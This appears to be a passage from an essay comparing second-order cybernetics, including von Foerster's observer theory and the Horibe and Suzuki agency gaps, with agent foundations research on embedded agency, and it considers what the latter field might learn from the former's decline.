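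Elshatlawy and colleagues say that without an observer there is no clear distinction between inside and outside, but their definition of an observer already requires that distinction. If the boundary exists before any observer does, their statement is false. If another observer has to draw it, we can ask who drew that observer's boundary. Maturana and Varela had an answer for cells, which make their own membranes, but it doesn't apply to thermostats.

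Elshatlawy and colleagues also count a neural network that adjusts its weights to reduce its errors as an example of second-order cybernetics. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) uses the term similarly for a design in which one control level watches a group of AI agents and can merge, split or override them. This control of control may be good engineering, but von Foerster would have asked about the engineer who chose the network's measure of error or decided when agents should merge. Both designs add a level of control but leave that person outside the system.

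Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, separate a system more clearly from the person describing it. They distinguish the large-scale variables that a system itself generates and responds to from those that an observer uses to summarise it, and then look for agency in two gaps. The internal gap is between what the system anticipates and what happens, and the external gap is between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them.

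The internal gap looks useful because an experimenter can create it. The bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, apparently because warmth usually means it has entered a gut, where oxygen will soon run out. If the experimenter warms the bacteria but keeps oxygen plentiful, the anticipation is wrong and its effects are easy to see. Bacteria that evolve where the usual link between warmth and oxygen is reversed lose some of the response, so the response belongs to the organism and isn't fixed by chemistry alone. The external gap is more doubtful, since it can grow with the observer's ignorance. An Enigma machine would have looked more like an agent to a puzzled radio operator than to Rejewski, who had worked out its wiring.

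In *Cybernetic Materials for a Theory of Intelligent Systems*, Monga uses von Foerster and others to argue that living intelligence goes beyond what a Turing machine can do, because animals can rebuild their models when something entirely new happens. Demski and Garrabrant agree that an agent must be able to think of new possibilities, and count this among their unsolved problems. Monga's argument that doing so takes more than computation is weak. He notes that most differential equations have no solution in elementary functions, but a computer can still approximate the solutions of many such equations as closely as anyone likes, which is how astronomers predict the positions of planets.

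Monga also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. If computing is only deduction from what a computer already has, it seems the computer can never learn anything new by computing. Logical induction, which lets a reasoner be unsure what its own beliefs imply, was built for this puzzle. For example, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but someone who knows the rules doesn't know the answer and would learn something if a computer worked it out.

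The cybernetician Mick Ashby objects in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* that an abstract observer has dominated the field since 1974, and he proposes putting models at the centre instead. That would bring cyberneticians closer to the question of what kind of model fits inside an agent.

Neither programme seems to have used the other's results. Demski and Garrabrant cite logicians, economists and philosophers, but not von Foerster, Maturana or Varela. The existing connections are through biology, which has brought some of Varela's concerns into machine learning. Horibe and Suzuki cite Maturana and Varela, and Barandiaran wrote his 2009 paper with Di Paolo, who had added adaptivity to the theory of autopoiesis.

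### What could agent foundations learn from cybernetics?

"Every agent is part of its world" and "every observation has an observer" are both true, but neither helps much by itself. Von Foerster's followers often stopped at the general statement about observers, and his formalism ended up applying to everything. Agent foundations researchers do better when they specify which result fails once the agent is part of its world, and in which world it fails. Wyeth and Hutter's result about joint AIXI is an example.

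Another lesson is that theorists who keep talking to the people who train and test AI systems are more likely to hear when an idealisation is no longer useful. Once the American Society for Cybernetics had narrowed its focus to second-order questions, few people remained who would have asked what the theory was good for. Opinion is already divided on agent foundations. *Agent Foundations*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the work appears, notes that some people think the work is necessary for making AI safe and that others prefer more prosaic approaches.

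Von Foerster's laboratory relied on a few sympathetic officials at one agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid for much of the work on embedded agency, but in 2024 it stopped supporting its agent foundations team and turned mainly to policy and public communication. The researchers have other possible sponsors, but their position is uncomfortably similar to the laboratory's.

If agency depends on where someone draws the line around a system, reports about agency should follow von Foerster's advice and say who drew the line and why. For example, a company might report that its AI model has no lasting goals. That could be true of the model alone but false of the model together with its memory, its tools and the company's instructions.

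The comparison with cybernetics has several limits. The decline of cybernetics is poor evidence that a field dies because its ideas are hard to test, since lack of money and the departure of the engineers probably caused most of it. Agent foundations never had laboratories full of engineers to lose. Its results can also accumulate, because later researchers can find and repair gaps in a proof, whereas von Foerster never specified his operator, so nobody could correct it.

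The largest difference is that agent foundations may have a deadline. Demski and Garrabrant want better concepts before developers build very powerful systems. If those systems arrive first, a correct theory could come too late to help with them. A 2025 LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov argues that long-horizon research keeps its value even if powerful AI arrives soon. Von Foerster had no such deadline, since a theory of how people observe would be just as useful fifty years later.
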